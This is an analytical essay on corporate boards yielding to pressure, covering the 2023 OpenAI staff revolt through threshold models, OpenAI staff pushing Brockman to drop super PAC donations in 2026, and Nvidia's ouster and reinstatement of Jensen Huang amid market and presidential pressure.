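Helen Toner's remark that the destruction of OpenAI could be consistent with its mission makes sense in these terms. Staff cited the remark, without naming her, in the letter demanding that the board resign, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil*, an Associated Press report from 20 November 2023. They presented it as evidence that the directors were unfit. But for a director who thinks that an untrustworthy leader would harm the mission more than losing the company would, D is smaller than Y, so no threat to destroy the company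 should change the director's decision, however believable it is.

Suppose a nonprofit's directors score harm to the mission from 0 to 100, with the company's collapse at 25, an empty threat at 4 and reinstatement at 27. The formula gives q* = 23 ÷ 21, or about 110%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the board should hold even if certain everyone will leave.

This result assumes that the staff's work ends when the company does. Once Microsoft offered to employ them, they could continue the same work for a commercial company whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that Altman's removal might shift commercialisation out of OpenAI rather than slow it. If that prospect raises D from 25 to 50, q* falls to 23 ÷ 46, or 50%, and a board that would never have yielded now yields at even odds.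 This is plausibly what Toner meant when she later testified that Microsoft's offer had "changed the calculus".

Directors of the same nonprofit can also disagree about D. Sutskever said in his deposition that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that it "definitely" would not have in November 2023. He and Toner had accepted the same mission and voted for the same dismissal, but he was the first of the two to change his position in response to the threat to the company.

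A board might hope to discourage threats by announcing that it is willing to lose the company, since nobody gains from making a threat that cannot work. This can succeed if the people making the threat would suffer from carrying it out. OpenAI's employees had another employer ready to hire them, and the remark gave them one more reason to think their jobs were unsafe with this board, so it probably raised q.

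### How one person can start or stop a revolt

The value of q depends on hundreds of employees, each of whom watches what the others do. An employee who resigns alone loses a job without changing the board's decision, but 700 resigning together may change it. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) analyses decisions of this kind. It defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point at which the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. Strikes are one of its examples. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than those with it, because being one of a few strikers is more dangerous for them.

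His main illustration is a crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in. The two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have joined.

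Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will act after seeing only one rioter. This single replacement reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, even though the two crowds are almost identical. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

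The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the proportion of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the proportion who have joined by time t. Then:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

If 60% have joined, the next count will include everyone whose threshold is 60% or less. People stop joining when the proportion who have joined equals the proportion willing to join at that level. Small changes in the spread of thresholds can also have large effects. Granovetter modeled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds for rioting followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As the spread widened, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

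An outside job offer can restart a stalled revolt. Suppose that something makes joining Granovetter's second crowd slightly safer, lowering every threshold above zero by one. The two people who needed to see two rioters now need to see only one, so they join the first. The person who used to need three now needs two and joins as well, and the rest of the crowd follows. A guarantee of another job could have the same effect on a workforce, even if it changed each employee's willingness only a little.

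Friendships can change who joins a riot in the model. Granovetter considered someone with a threshold of 50% in a crowd where 48 of 100 people have rioted. This person knows 20 members of the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger. The weighted proportion of rioters is then 63 ÷ 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins. Friendships can also stop a riot from spreading. In simulations of the first crowd, where everyone riots if all are strangers, adding friendships usually left just one rioter because the chain of people joining was so easy to break.

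### The OpenAI staff letter

The letter demanding the board's resignation circulated on Monday 20 November 2023. Its signatories wrote that they might leave to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft, and would do so imminently unless every director resigned and the two men returned. They also asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, a former director.

The letter had about 505 signatures when journalists first reported it that morning. Within about a day it had more than 700, at a company of some 770 employees. *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, which draws on Brockman's account, later put the share at about 95%, or roughly 730 people, and other later counts exceed 750. The Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

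When the letter had 505 signatures, about 66% of the staff had signed it. At least 195 of the remaining 265 then signed, about three-quarters of them. The threshold model offers an obvious explanation, since anyone who was waiting for a clear majority now had one. But some of the 195 may have been asleep or not yet seen the letter when the first 505 signed. The most informative period was before the letter became public, when the organisers were collecting the first few dozen names, but no public record shows the order in which most people signed.

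OpenAI had good conditions for a cascade. Employees had spent the weekend together in homes and back gardens around the Bay Area, discussing what to do. They signed a shared online document, so they could easily see how many colleagues had signed. Brockman said the document crashed under the traffic. Murati signed first, and Sutskever's signature was even more informative, because it showed hesitant colleagues that one of the directors who had dismissed Altman now wanted him back.

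The directors could not infer q directly from the number of signatures. Signing takes a minute and doesn't commit anyone to leaving, while resigning means giving up a job and perhaps unvested shares. A person might sign after 100 colleagues have signed but resign only after 500 have resigned. The letter still made resignations more likely, because everyone could see how many others were prepared to consider leaving.

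The threat did not have to involve the whole staff. The board could have replaced many employees over time, but a few dozen senior researchers and engineers held knowledge that was hard to replace.

### Microsoft's job offer and the Thrive share sale

A threat to walk out is easier to doubt when walking out would cost people their wages, as it did for some of the workers who protested at the supermarket chain Market Basket in 2014. Microsoft removed much of that cost for OpenAI's staff, who wrote in their letter that it had assured them there were positions for everyone. Microsoft's Kevin Scott then said publicly that the company would match their pay. Salesforce, a business software company, made a similar offer to OpenAI's researchers.

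Microsoft's internal estimate for absorbing the team was about $25 billion, an average of about $32 million for each of 770 people. Packages would have varied enormously, but an average that high makes sense only if Microsoft expected to compensate people for their OpenAI shares as well as pay their salaries.

When the board dismissed Altman, Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff of a private company can sell shares to investors at a set price. According to press reports, the offer would value OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier in 2023. Many employees could use the money to buy a house or secure their retirement. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead only after Altman returned.

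The share sale to Thrive gave staff a strong reason to want Altman back. Because the sale seemed to depend on him, staying under the board's chosen leader did not secure the money. Resigning therefore meant giving up less than it would have if Thrive had promised to buy the shares whoever ran OpenAI. With that promise, employees would have had a good reason to stay at least until they were paid.

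An invented example connects these incentives with Granovetter's thresholds. An employee's shares are worth $5 million if everyone stays, and they lose value in proportion to the fraction of colleagues, x, who leave. The shares are then worth 5(1 − x) million dollars. Microsoft offers a package that replaces $3 million of this. On money alone, the employee should leave when:

5(1 − x) < 3, or x > 0.4

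This employee's threshold is 40%. It would be 80% if the best alternative replaced only $1 million. A generous outside offer therefore makes each person more willing to leave, and each departure makes the remaining shares worth less to everyone still deciding.

It is uncertain how many employees would have gone to Microsoft. In December 2023 an OpenAI employee told Business Insider that nobody had wanted to work there, and a former employee called the threat a kind of successful bluff. But the staff could have gone elsewhere, or to a new company led by Altman, and the earlier calculation shows that a board may be right to yield even when it suspects a bluff. OpenAI's directors could have waited to see whether employees left, but they would have risked losing some of them permanently.

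### Computing power and the rights of cloud investors

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's computers to train its models and run ChatGPT. On 18 November, Forbes reported that investors hoped to make the board's position untenable through a revolt by senior researchers, a lawsuit and the withholding of Microsoft's cloud computing credits. The report relied on an unnamed source, and no public evidence shows that Microsoft threatened to cut OpenAI off. The directors could recognise the danger without an explicit threat. According to Semafor, Microsoft had so far paid only a fraction of its latest $10 billion commitment, much of it in the form of computing.

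The fullest official account of this kind of dependence comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law in the United States. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff used internal documents from the five companies to examine what the investors had obtained besides a share of future profits. The rights differed between partnerships, and redactions often hide which company held which:

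- At least one cloud company's executives had the opportunity to advise the AI developer, and at least one partnership entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions.
- Several partnerships restricted the developer's dealings with other cloud companies. At least one effectively prevented the developer from releasing a new model before offering it on its partner's cloud.
- The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. Anthropic's publicly reported commitments were at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google.
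- Investors gained access to some of the developers' technology and confidential financial information, and at least one partnership let the companies place engineers inside each other's teams.

None of these rights gives the cloud companies a vote on who is chief executive. Amazon and Google, for example, reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Their leverage comes from how hard it is for a developer to switch providers. Contracts can tie it to one cloud company, and moving its systems to different specialised chips may take a long time, according to the FTC. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019.

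The investor usually has less to lose from a break. One cloud company noted in an internal document that if its partner ran out of money, it could sell the computing capacity to other customers or use it itself. Microsoft was also protected by its rights to OpenAI's technology. During the crisis, Nadella told an interviewer that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", along with the people, computing power and data. Stock market investors seemed to think Microsoft would be safe, since its shares rose 2% to a record high that Monday.

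Nadella may have been trying to reassure customers, and losing OpenAI would surely have been expensive and disruptive for Microsoft. The FTC's staff made no finding that any of the partnerships broke the law. But the board was in the weaker position, because a break would have threatened OpenAI's existence, while Microsoft could have recovered much of what it had spent and hired the people who knew how to use the technology.

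### Why the staff signed

The more than 700 people who signed the letter may have had different reasons for doing so. Money, loyalty to Altman, fear for the company and pressure from colleagues could each explain the signatures, but Granovetter warned against inferring motives from a crowd's behaviour, and the signatures alone don't establish any of these.

Money was a strong motive for people who had valuable shares and expected to sell them soon. According to the employee who spoke to Business Insider, long-serving staff with the most money at stake drafted the letter and began phoning colleagues on Sunday night. This is one person's account, but it fits the incentives. Money explains less about recent recruits, who had few shares to sell. It also explains less about why staff preferred Altman's return to an offer from Microsoft at matching pay, unless they doubted that Microsoft would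 replace their shares.

Loyalty to Altman best explains the first resignations. Jakub Pachocki and other researchers resigned on Friday, before anyone had promised them jobs. But loyalty cannot have been everyone's motive, since Murati signed the letter despite having supplied much of the evidence against him.

Murati gave her own explanation at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco in June 2026. She said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned, and that she had felt she must act quickly once she realised how catastrophic the board's decision might be, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report. By then she had left to found her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, so she had little need to please Altman, but after Toner's testimony she had a reason to present her conduct as steady and principled.

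Sutskever also told the jury that he had signed to try to save the company, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. No one can check his denial that he worried about his own shares, but his conduct before the dismissal supports it somewhat. He spent months preparing to remove the chief executive just before a large share sale, which would have been reckless if he cared mostly about his shares.

Fear for OpenAI was reasonable but partly self-fulfilling. The company was in danger mainly because its staff might leave, and each signature increased that danger, which persuaded more people to sign. Noam Brown, a research scientist, wrote that unless Altman and Brockman came back there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". He and his colleagues were creating that risk, though no single employee could have ended it by refusing to sign.

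Pressure from colleagues probably mattered most near the end. Once 90% of the staff had signed a visible list, a missing name looked like support for the board. A junior employee who expected Altman to return would have had an obvious reason to sign, whatever they thought of him. The late-night calls are direct but limited evidence of persuasion. No good evidence shows how many people signed against their own judgment.

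These accounts do not support assigning a percentage to each motive, but the order of events helps to separate them. Loyalty can account for the earliest resignations, money and fear for the organisers and the large middle group of signatories, and pressure for some of the last signatures. For anyone who owned shares, fear for the company was almost the same as fear for their savings. The letter therefore showed that the staff would not work under the board, but not that nine in ten of them thought the directors were wrong about Altman.

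### How staff made OpenAI's president back down in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI's employees put pressure on Greg Brockman, one of the leaders they had helped to restore. He and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections). It supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, and it had announced that the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Some employees saw the donations as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Brockman said he had given the money in a personal capacity.

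At a tense meeting in May, OpenAI staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's links with Leading the Future, an employee told Transformer (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On 1 June, Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of a public statement declaring that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI, according to internal messages reported in Lovely (2026), *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*.

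Some employees welcomed the statement, but it omitted that Lehane had advised on the creation of Leading the Future and that the head of an affiliated group had described OpenAI to Transformer as one of its funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money.

Ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack. He said he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here", and that he and his wife had no plans to donate more "at this time". He made no public announcement. The New York Times first reported the message on 30 September.

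The staff's complaints may have influenced company policy as well. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. In the weeks after employees expressed their disappointment, it dropped that support and endorsed a much stricter bill, SB 315. Leading the Future's affiliate, Build American AI, later endorsed SB 315 too, after the bill had passed.

Brockman's message is good evidence that the staff's unhappiness affected him, because he said he regretted it. It was probably not the only cause of his reversal. The second donation was due in the first quarter and was already late, and in May he had said that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that favours stricter safety rules, attributed his reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it had an interest in claiming a victory. In July,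 about a month after Brockman's message, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven current employees had given Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000.

No published account describes an organised threat to resign. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving an organisation from trying to change it by complaining, and argued that complaints carry more weight when people can leave. OpenAI's researchers could easily find work at a rival, and Brockman could know this without anyone threatening to resign.

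He also lost little by giving way. He kept his post and $25 million of his own money, and he left himself free to donate later. Leading the Future still had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so his decision did not cripple it. Y in the inequality was therefore small, so even a slight risk of losing valued staff could outweigh it. Reversing a chief executive's dismissal is a much larger concession, which is why it took a threat from almost the whole company.

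The employees' influence had limits. OpenAI did not reverse the dismissal of the three safety researchers, which became public on 1 October, the day after the report about Brockman's donation. Three people may have little power to change a company's decision if most of their colleagues stay at work, even if they are right about a danger.

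## Nvidia in November 2026 and the dispute over giving way

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models, and Jensen Huang, a co-founder, had led it since 1993. In November 2026 its directors accepted his resignation, publicly ruled out his return and then voted unanimously to reinstate him, all in less than two weeks. OpenAI's board had reversed itself faster, after a staff revolt. At Nvidia most of the visible pressure came from outside the company, through a collapse in the share price and a campaign by the US president.

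### From resignation to reinstatement

On 29 October [newspaper], citing government officials, linked [chief executive] to [woman], a former executive of [data-centre company] in Singapore. American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies, and suspected [data-centre company] of helping to move [chipmaker]'s restricted chips to China. [Chief executive] admitted an affair with her, and further reports described relationships with two [chipmaker] employees.

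These reports gave the directors two problems. Huang had misled them about his relationships, according to *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”*, an article by the Yale researchers Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Stephen Henriques and Tian (2026). The government might also act against Nvidia if it concluded that Huang had endangered national security.

According to Fried's article defending the directors, *Harvard Law professor* (2026), the board announced an investigation on 8 November and accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November. Nvidia made the resignation public the next day. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the board's first chair. The shares opened 12% to 14% lower but were down about 4% by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim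 CEO* (2026).

On 17 November Huang wrote on X that he "would be honored" to return. Later that day Jones told investors that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO" and that a search firm was looking for a successor (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback*). Jones said that Huang had resigned voluntarily after disclosing behaviour that broke the company's code of conduct, but the Yale researchers write that he left under pressure from the board. The next day Jones told employees that the directors had acted over Huang's personal conduct and a "lack of candor".

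Nvidia's shares fell sharply over the rest of that week. The directors reportedly met late on Sunday 22 November, and Nvidia announced on Monday that they had voted unanimously to bring Huang back as president, chief executive and director. It said discussions with him had satisfied them about his candour and ability to lead. It added that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident that his return posed no national security risk. Jones remained chair, and Kress returned to her job as finance chief.

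### The market, the staff and Huang's allies

The shares rose about 34% on the day of the announcement. Fried puts the gain at nearly $1 trillion, which implies that Nvidia was worth about $2.9 trillion at the end of the previous week. It had been worth about $4 trillion on the day Huang's departure became public, so it had lost roughly a quarter of its value in little more than a week.

Their decision was not the only possible cause. The Commerce and Justice departments had confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, and The Wall Street Journal had reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, was investigating Nvidia's disclosures. Other AI companies' shares fell too. Nvidia's shares rose nearly 5% on the evening Jones ruled out Huang's return, but the company had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about $7 billion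 more than analysts expected.

The jump on 23 November is better evidence of how much investors valued Huang, because it followed a single piece of news. The news also seems to have been a surprise, since the odds of Huang's return on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket flipped only within minutes of the announcement.

Nvidia's staff are a much less likely cause of the reversal. When asked on the earnings call about keeping talented people, Kress said that employees had "diverse opinions" and that it was "business as usual". She had an obvious reason to sound calm, but she described a divided workforce, unlike OpenAI's in 2023. Madhani and Rugaber (2026) say in an Associated Press report, *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*, that thousands of people signed an online petition for Huang's return. Signing a public petition took little effort and did not commit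 anyone to leaving Nvidia.

Huang's business allies began lobbying within hours of his resignation, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026). The group reportedly included Uber founder Travis Kalanick, Goldman Sachs executive John Underwood, and the technology investors Gavin Baker, Brad Gerstner and Marc Andreessen. One ally arranged a 45-minute call between Huang and Vice President JD Vance. The people involved kept Kress out of the talks, although she was running the company.

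Elon Musk also lobbied for Huang, and many founders joined in publicly. Paul Graham of Y Combinator wrote that everyone in technology thought the board had made a huge mistake "except the board", whose members were "not in tech" (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). In fact, several directors had backgrounds in technology. Jones had been chief executive of Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips, and another director had been its finance chief. Two more had been venture capitalists and early investors in Nvidia.

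Many of these supporters had their own reasons to want Huang back. Nvidia invests in other AI companies, and some investors feared that this support would weaken or collapse without him. The group closely fits the description of an informal elite network, but there is little evidence that it changed directors' minds. Its clearest contribution was connecting Huang with the vice president.

### Trump, Vance and the security assurances

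President Donald Trump said he "would not mind" if Nvidia took Huang back, CBS News' *Trump says he "would not mind" if Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang* reported. Jones ruled out Huang's return after that, on 17 November, so the directors were at first willing to disappoint the president.

Trump's campaign became more direct after he returned from China at the end of that week. According to a New York Times report that Stanciuc summarised, he asked Vance to talk to Huang, and the two spoke privately over the weekend. Vance worked to get the board an assurance that the administration did not see Huang as a national security threat, and a statement that Huang was not facing criminal charges. Trump said he had first checked with Todd Blanche, the attorney general, and Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, to avoid recommending Huang and then having "somebody get indicted".

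On the day of the announcement, Trump told CNBC that he had spoken to the directors and "convinced them". Accounts differ on whether he took part in their Sunday meeting. *Incompetent or pragmatic?* (Forlini and Kahn, 2026) reports that he told CNBC he dialled in. *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he did not say whether he had joined, only that he was "represented" there. The second account fits his remark that he had been speaking to the board "directly and indirectly". Trump clearly claimed to have spoken directly with directors, but it is not clear that he attended the meeting.

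The details of Vance's part are also uncertain. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who heard Huang's closed-door testimony on 1 December, said Huang had told lawmakers that Vance phoned the board to "convince them to reinstate Jensen" (Lotz, 2026, *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him*). At a public hearing two days later, Huang gave a milder account, saying that Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board and that Trump had called him twice while Huang was out of office (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The accounts could both be true, since Vance could have offered reassurance and urged Huang's return in the same call. But Khanna was a political opponent of Vance relaying someone else's testimony, and Huang was not on the board when Vance contacted it.

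Madhani and Rugaber report that two cabinet members, Howard Lutnick and Scott Bessent, also helped persuade the directors. Bessent, the treasury secretary, had called for a "dramatic shake-up" at Nvidia the week before.

The assurances were narrower than the board's announcement implied. Trump told CNBC that the government had given them "at least with everything we know", and he wrote that it had "no reason to believe" Huang's return was a risk. The directors then said they were confident there was no risk, although the criminal investigation of Megaspeed was continuing. A statement that someone is not facing charges reflects only the state of the investigation when it is made. Because this one came from the head of the government conducting the investigation, any official who later found evidence against Huang would have to contradict the president. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general,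 said that Trump's intervention "does not bode well" for impartial enforcement of federal law.

#### Trump's Nvidia shares

Trump also had a financial stake in Nvidia, worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025 according to his disclosures, up from between $615,000 and $1.3 million a year earlier. It was among his three largest holdings in individual companies. He bought up to $380,000 more in the weeks before the scandal. If his stake was still within the end-of-2025 range just before the announcement, it would have gained between about $4 million and $20 million that Monday.

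The White House replied that outside institutions manage the president's portfolio using computer models that copy recognised indexes, and that neither he nor his family can influence the trades. Nothing in the disclosures indicates that he directed the trades or that his advisers had classified information. Gioino reports that Richard Painter, chief ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, saw two dangers in such holdings. A president might trade on inside information, or might favour policies that raise the value of what he owns. The White House's reply addresses only the first danger, since Trump would profit from a rise in Nvidia's shares whoever had bought them for him.

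Asked whether the market's fall had influenced him, Trump said "probably so" but added that the long term mattered more. He also had other political reasons, since he had staked economic growth on AI and said he feared that a Chinese company might hire Huang.

### How a president's pressure differs from an investor's

An investor who wants a chief executive back can sell shares, vote against directors, sue the company or refuse to put in more money. These methods usually have some downside for the investor, and the size of the holding limits them. A president can harm a company without owning any of it or sharing the loss.

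Nvidia depends on the American government in ways it cannot easily change. It needs export licences to sell advanced chips in China, and the administration bargains over the terms. Huang told lawmakers that Trump had first wanted 50% of Nvidia's Chinese sales of one chip, the H200, before settling for 25%, according to a press report cited in *Khanna says Vance ‘has a lot to answer for’ after Huang’s testimony* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI might, with difficulty, have found another supplier of computing power, but only the American government can grant Nvidia these licences.

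Nvidia had already received a request from the White House that was hard to refuse. The company gave $25 million towards a new White House ballroom, according to the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks. Khanna said that someone at the White House, though not Trump, had asked Huang for the donation, and that Huang made it while officials were reviewing export policy. Huang told the lawmakers that the donation and the review were unconnected. *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the New York Times has also found a dozen ties between the Trump family and Nvidia.

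The published accounts cited here describe reassurances, and none describes an explicit threat from Trump or Vance to the directors. But a promise that the government will not act against a company matters only because the government could act, and directors who rely on licences would understand the risk of refusing without being told.

Directors can compare an investor's forecast with other forecasts, but they also had to consider a government official's assurance, and they could not inspect the intelligence behind it. This gave the administration influence over both what the directors expected to lose by refusing and what they expected to lose by giving way. The falling share price increased the first, and the assurance reduced the second. Trump understood how the two worked together, remarking that the directors had been "a lot easier to convince" after the shares had fallen than a week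 and a half earlier.

Politicians do have one claim to a board's attention that investors lack, because an elected government is responsible for national security. Whether Huang was a security risk was therefore a question for officials. Trump answered that question, but he also answered whether Huang should run Nvidia, which was for the directors to decide and over which Trump had no legal authority.

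### Inquiries and lawsuits still open

The directors reinstated Huang before several inquiries had finished, and these were still open in early December:

- A committee of independent directors, with its own lawyers, is investigating the reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. The board said that this work would continue to its conclusion.
- The Commerce and Justice departments are conducting the criminal investigation into Megaspeed. They have said that Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025.
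- The SEC is examining whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, according to The Wall Street Journal.
- California's Department of Justice has asked whether Nvidia's advanced chips or confidential information may have reached China, and whether the company misled investors and the public.
- Committees of both houses of Congress are investigating Nvidia's dealings and its compliance with export controls.

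House lawmakers questioned Huang for more than 11 hours on 1 December. In his opening statement, he denied giving Alice Huang confidential information, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. At the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, he accepted that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China but said the company had followed the export rules. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant records, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

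Senator Pete Ricketts called for the committee to subpoena the directors as well. It has already authorised a subpoena for Lutnick, the commerce secretary, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Elizabeth Warren, who is due to chair the committee, has called the reinstatement "reckless" and says the board owes Congress answers.

Shareholders have filed at least three lawsuits. One, a proposed class action filed before the resignation, accuses Nvidia and Huang of misleading investors about the risks, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Over CEO's Fling With Suspected Spy*. Another accuses directors and executives of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring warning signs, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair*.

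The most recent suit, reported on 7 December, alleges that the directors breached their duties by reinstating Huang before the independent investigation was complete, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia board sued over Jensen Huang's reinstatement amid probe into affair* (2026). The unfinished investigation is probably the plaintiff's best point, since courts defer only to directors who were properly informed. The plaintiff's main difficulty will be showing that shareholders lost money through a decision that raised the share price by a third.

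The board has so far responded by adding controls while keeping the same directors. On 17 November it set up a committee on national security and export controls. It announced Huang's return together with a search for a chief compliance officer, who will report to a board committee.

### The case for yielding

Jesse Fried's defence of the directors begins with the premise that they serve stockholders. Most of his opponents accept this premise, so the disagreement is mainly about what serves shareholders. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Kathleen Day, who teaches corporate governance at Johns Hopkins University, used the same premise to argue that shareholders should demand a new board.

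#### What the share price can prove

Fried judges that question largely by the share price. Nvidia's gain on 23 November was the largest one-day gain in dollars that any company had ever made, and he calls the rehiring one of the best governance decisions ever by that standard. He argues that company rules exist to protect stockholders, so it would make no sense to enforce them in a way that costs stockholders $1 trillion.

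The gain is strong evidence that shareholders preferred Huang's return to the uncertainty of the previous week. It is weaker evidence that he was worth $1 trillion more than a capable successor, because no successor existed. Part of the gain may have been relief that the confusion was over, and part may have reflected hopes of favourable treatment from a president who had just taken Huang's side. The rise mostly restored what the company had lost since the resignation. In early December Nvidia was worth about $3.8 trillion, compared with nearly $6 trillion in October.

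A share price also cannot reflect facts that investors do not know. The market's estimate will look sound if the investigations find that Huang did nothing worse than hide his affairs, but if they find that he knowingly helped restricted chips reach China, investors will have valued his return on a false assumption and the directors will have acted before learning the truth.

#### Whether the directors had new information

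The premise that new information justified a new decision is more persuasive in principle. Fried thinks the directors let Huang go because a leak from inside the administration made them fear government action against Nvidia, and perhaps against themselves. Trump's assurance removed that fear. A board should reconsider when the reason for its decision disappears, and the directors would have been foolish to keep out an excellent chief executive because of a danger that no longer existed.

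But Jones had given the staff a different reason, that Huang had not been candid. If this was the real reason, an assurance about national security did not address it. Only the directors' own conversations with Huang could have, and they have not said what he told them. If Fried is right that the directors acted out of fear of Washington, Jones gave employees and investors an incomplete account of the most important decision the board had made.

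Fried's evidence for his reading is that the directors reinstated Huang promptly once they had the assurance. But the market could explain the timing equally well. The assurance came at the end of a terrible week for the shares, so directors who cared only about the market would have voted to reinstate him the same night. It may be impossible to separate the two causes without the board's records.

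Fried also argues that the directors did the right thing even if they gave in to pressure. This amounts to judging the decision by its effect on the share price, which is reasonable for a single decision. As a general rule, however, it would require directors to give way whenever an executive's departure moves the price far enough, almost regardless of what the executive had done.

Other defenders argued more simply that the reversal was by then the less bad option. Jeff Christian, who runs an executive search firm, told Forlini and Kahn that Huang's absence was doing the company more harm than his return would. This argument does not depend on Trump's assurance or the directors' motives.

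### The case against yielding

The strongest objection from the Yale researchers and others is about the board's future authority over Huang. Peter Cohan, who teaches management at Babson College, argued that Huang has now seen that "he can do anything he wants". Nvidia's directors can still vote to dismiss him, but he has good reason to doubt that they would keep to the decision. They may therefore struggle to make him accept lesser penalties too, because a reprimand has less force if he does not fear dismissal.

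Fried expects the internal investigation to end in a pay cut and a reprimand, which he thinks would hold Huang accountable at little cost to shareholders. That is possible, and Huang has already lost his job for 11 days and still faces inquiries that the board does not control. But the members of the investigating committee joined the other directors in a unanimous vote declaring themselves satisfied with his candour, so they would have to contradict that vote to find that he misled them.

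The Yale researchers compare Huang with other chief executives who lost their jobs over misconduct. Hewlett-Packard forced out Mark Hurd in 2010 because his expense claims had hidden his involvement with a contractor, and Boeing removed Harry Stonecipher in 2005 for an affair that broke its code of conduct. Such executives do not normally return. These cases show that boards can enforce their rules, but neither man had founded his company, and neither departure cost anything like $1 trillion. The cases are therefore of little help in judging how much a board should sacrifice to enforce the same rules against a founder.

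Apple took back a founder, Steve Jobs, but 12 years after he left, and the researchers believe he had changed by then. At OpenAI, most of the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman left when he returned. Nvidia's directors stayed, and now supervise a man they had accused of a lack of candour and then welcomed back six days after ruling out his return.

#### Succession

Nvidia had no succession plan when the crisis began, according to Linda Ford, who heads the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland. Huang had as many as 60 people reporting to him, and the board had never had a chair. Ford told Forlini and Kahn that it is hard for directors to hold their position when a company's leadership is "built around one person".

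This is a serious criticism of the board, but not quite an argument against yielding. Directors who had prepared a successor might have held out with less harm to the company. Without one, they had more to lose by refusing Huang on 22 November, so their earlier failure made the reversal easier to justify that night. It also makes the share price weaker evidence, because some of the loss investors feared came from the board's failure to plan for replacing Huang.

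#### Independence and political pressure

Critics also doubted that the directors were independent enough of Huang to plan for his departure. Huamani and Chan list the ten who voted. Three had joined in 1993, the year Nvidia was founded, and a fourth in 1997. The lead independent director, Stephen Neal, was chairman emeritus of the company's longtime law firm. Nada Kakabadse, a professor at Henley Business School, would limit directors to eight years on a board, and half of the ten had served longer. Coles and colleagues measure co-option as the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. For Nvidia that share was at least 0.7, well above the average in their sample.

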